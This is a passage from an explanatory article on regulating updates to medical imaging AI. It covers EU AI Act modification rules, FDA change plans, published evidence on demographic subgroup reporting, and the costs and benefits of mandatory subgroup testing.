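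Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change that the maker planned in its first assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so the EU will have its own version of the change plan. Models already on the market before August 2028 come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether fine-tuning alone would qualify. If it does, some makers may avoid the new requirements by putting off updates, including those that would reduce inherited bias.

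### What makers publish

Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorized change plans through all three of its main routes to market. This shows that makers are using the plans, but not how many imaging models have one. Researchers could count those models, because the FDA names each plan and its version number in the device's authorization letter.

The evidence on demographic reporting is better, though it predates the current guidance. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed public FDA summaries for 130 AI devices and found that only 17 reported considering performance in demographic subgroups. A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues covered 692 devices authorized up to 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not report age.

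These figures describe what makers published, and some makers may have given the FDA unpublished subgroup results. The second review also counted descriptions of who took part, so the share of devices with separate results for each racial group is at most 3.6% and probably lower.

### How strict subgroup testing should be

The case for requiring makers to test updates is that they have both versions of the model and a test set, which few hospitals have. Makers also have a commercial reason to release an update that improves average performance even if it does worse for one group, so a voluntary system would rely on them to choose tests that could block their own products.

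Makers object to the cost, and the samples needed are large. At 5% prevalence, finding the 280 to 750 diseased patients needed to detect a 5-point change would take 5,600 to 15,000 scans for each group. In the example above, the new version found five fewer cases among 100 patients over 80. If it had found three cases that the old version missed and missed eight that the old version found, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a strict 3-point rule might block a harmless update.

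Delaying an update can also hurt the patients the rules are meant to protect. Suppose an update would raise sensitivity in patients over 80 from 75% to 85%, and the hospitals using the model see 200 such patients with the disease each year. Waiting six months for more test data would mean about 10 more missed cases. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argues that duplicate rules and an unclear definition of "substantial modification" delay patients' access to new technology, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. The association asked the EU to postpone the high-risk rules until August 2029.

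Small sample sizes are a strong objection to setting a fixed pass mark for every small group, but a weak one to publishing the results. A maker that has already tested both versions on 100 patients over 80 can report, with little extra work, that the new version detected the disease in 70 of them and the old one in 75, along with the uncertainty in those figures. Hospitals and regulators could then combine results from several updates or countries. For larger groups, such as men and women, makers of widely used products should usually be able to collect enough cases for a binding test.
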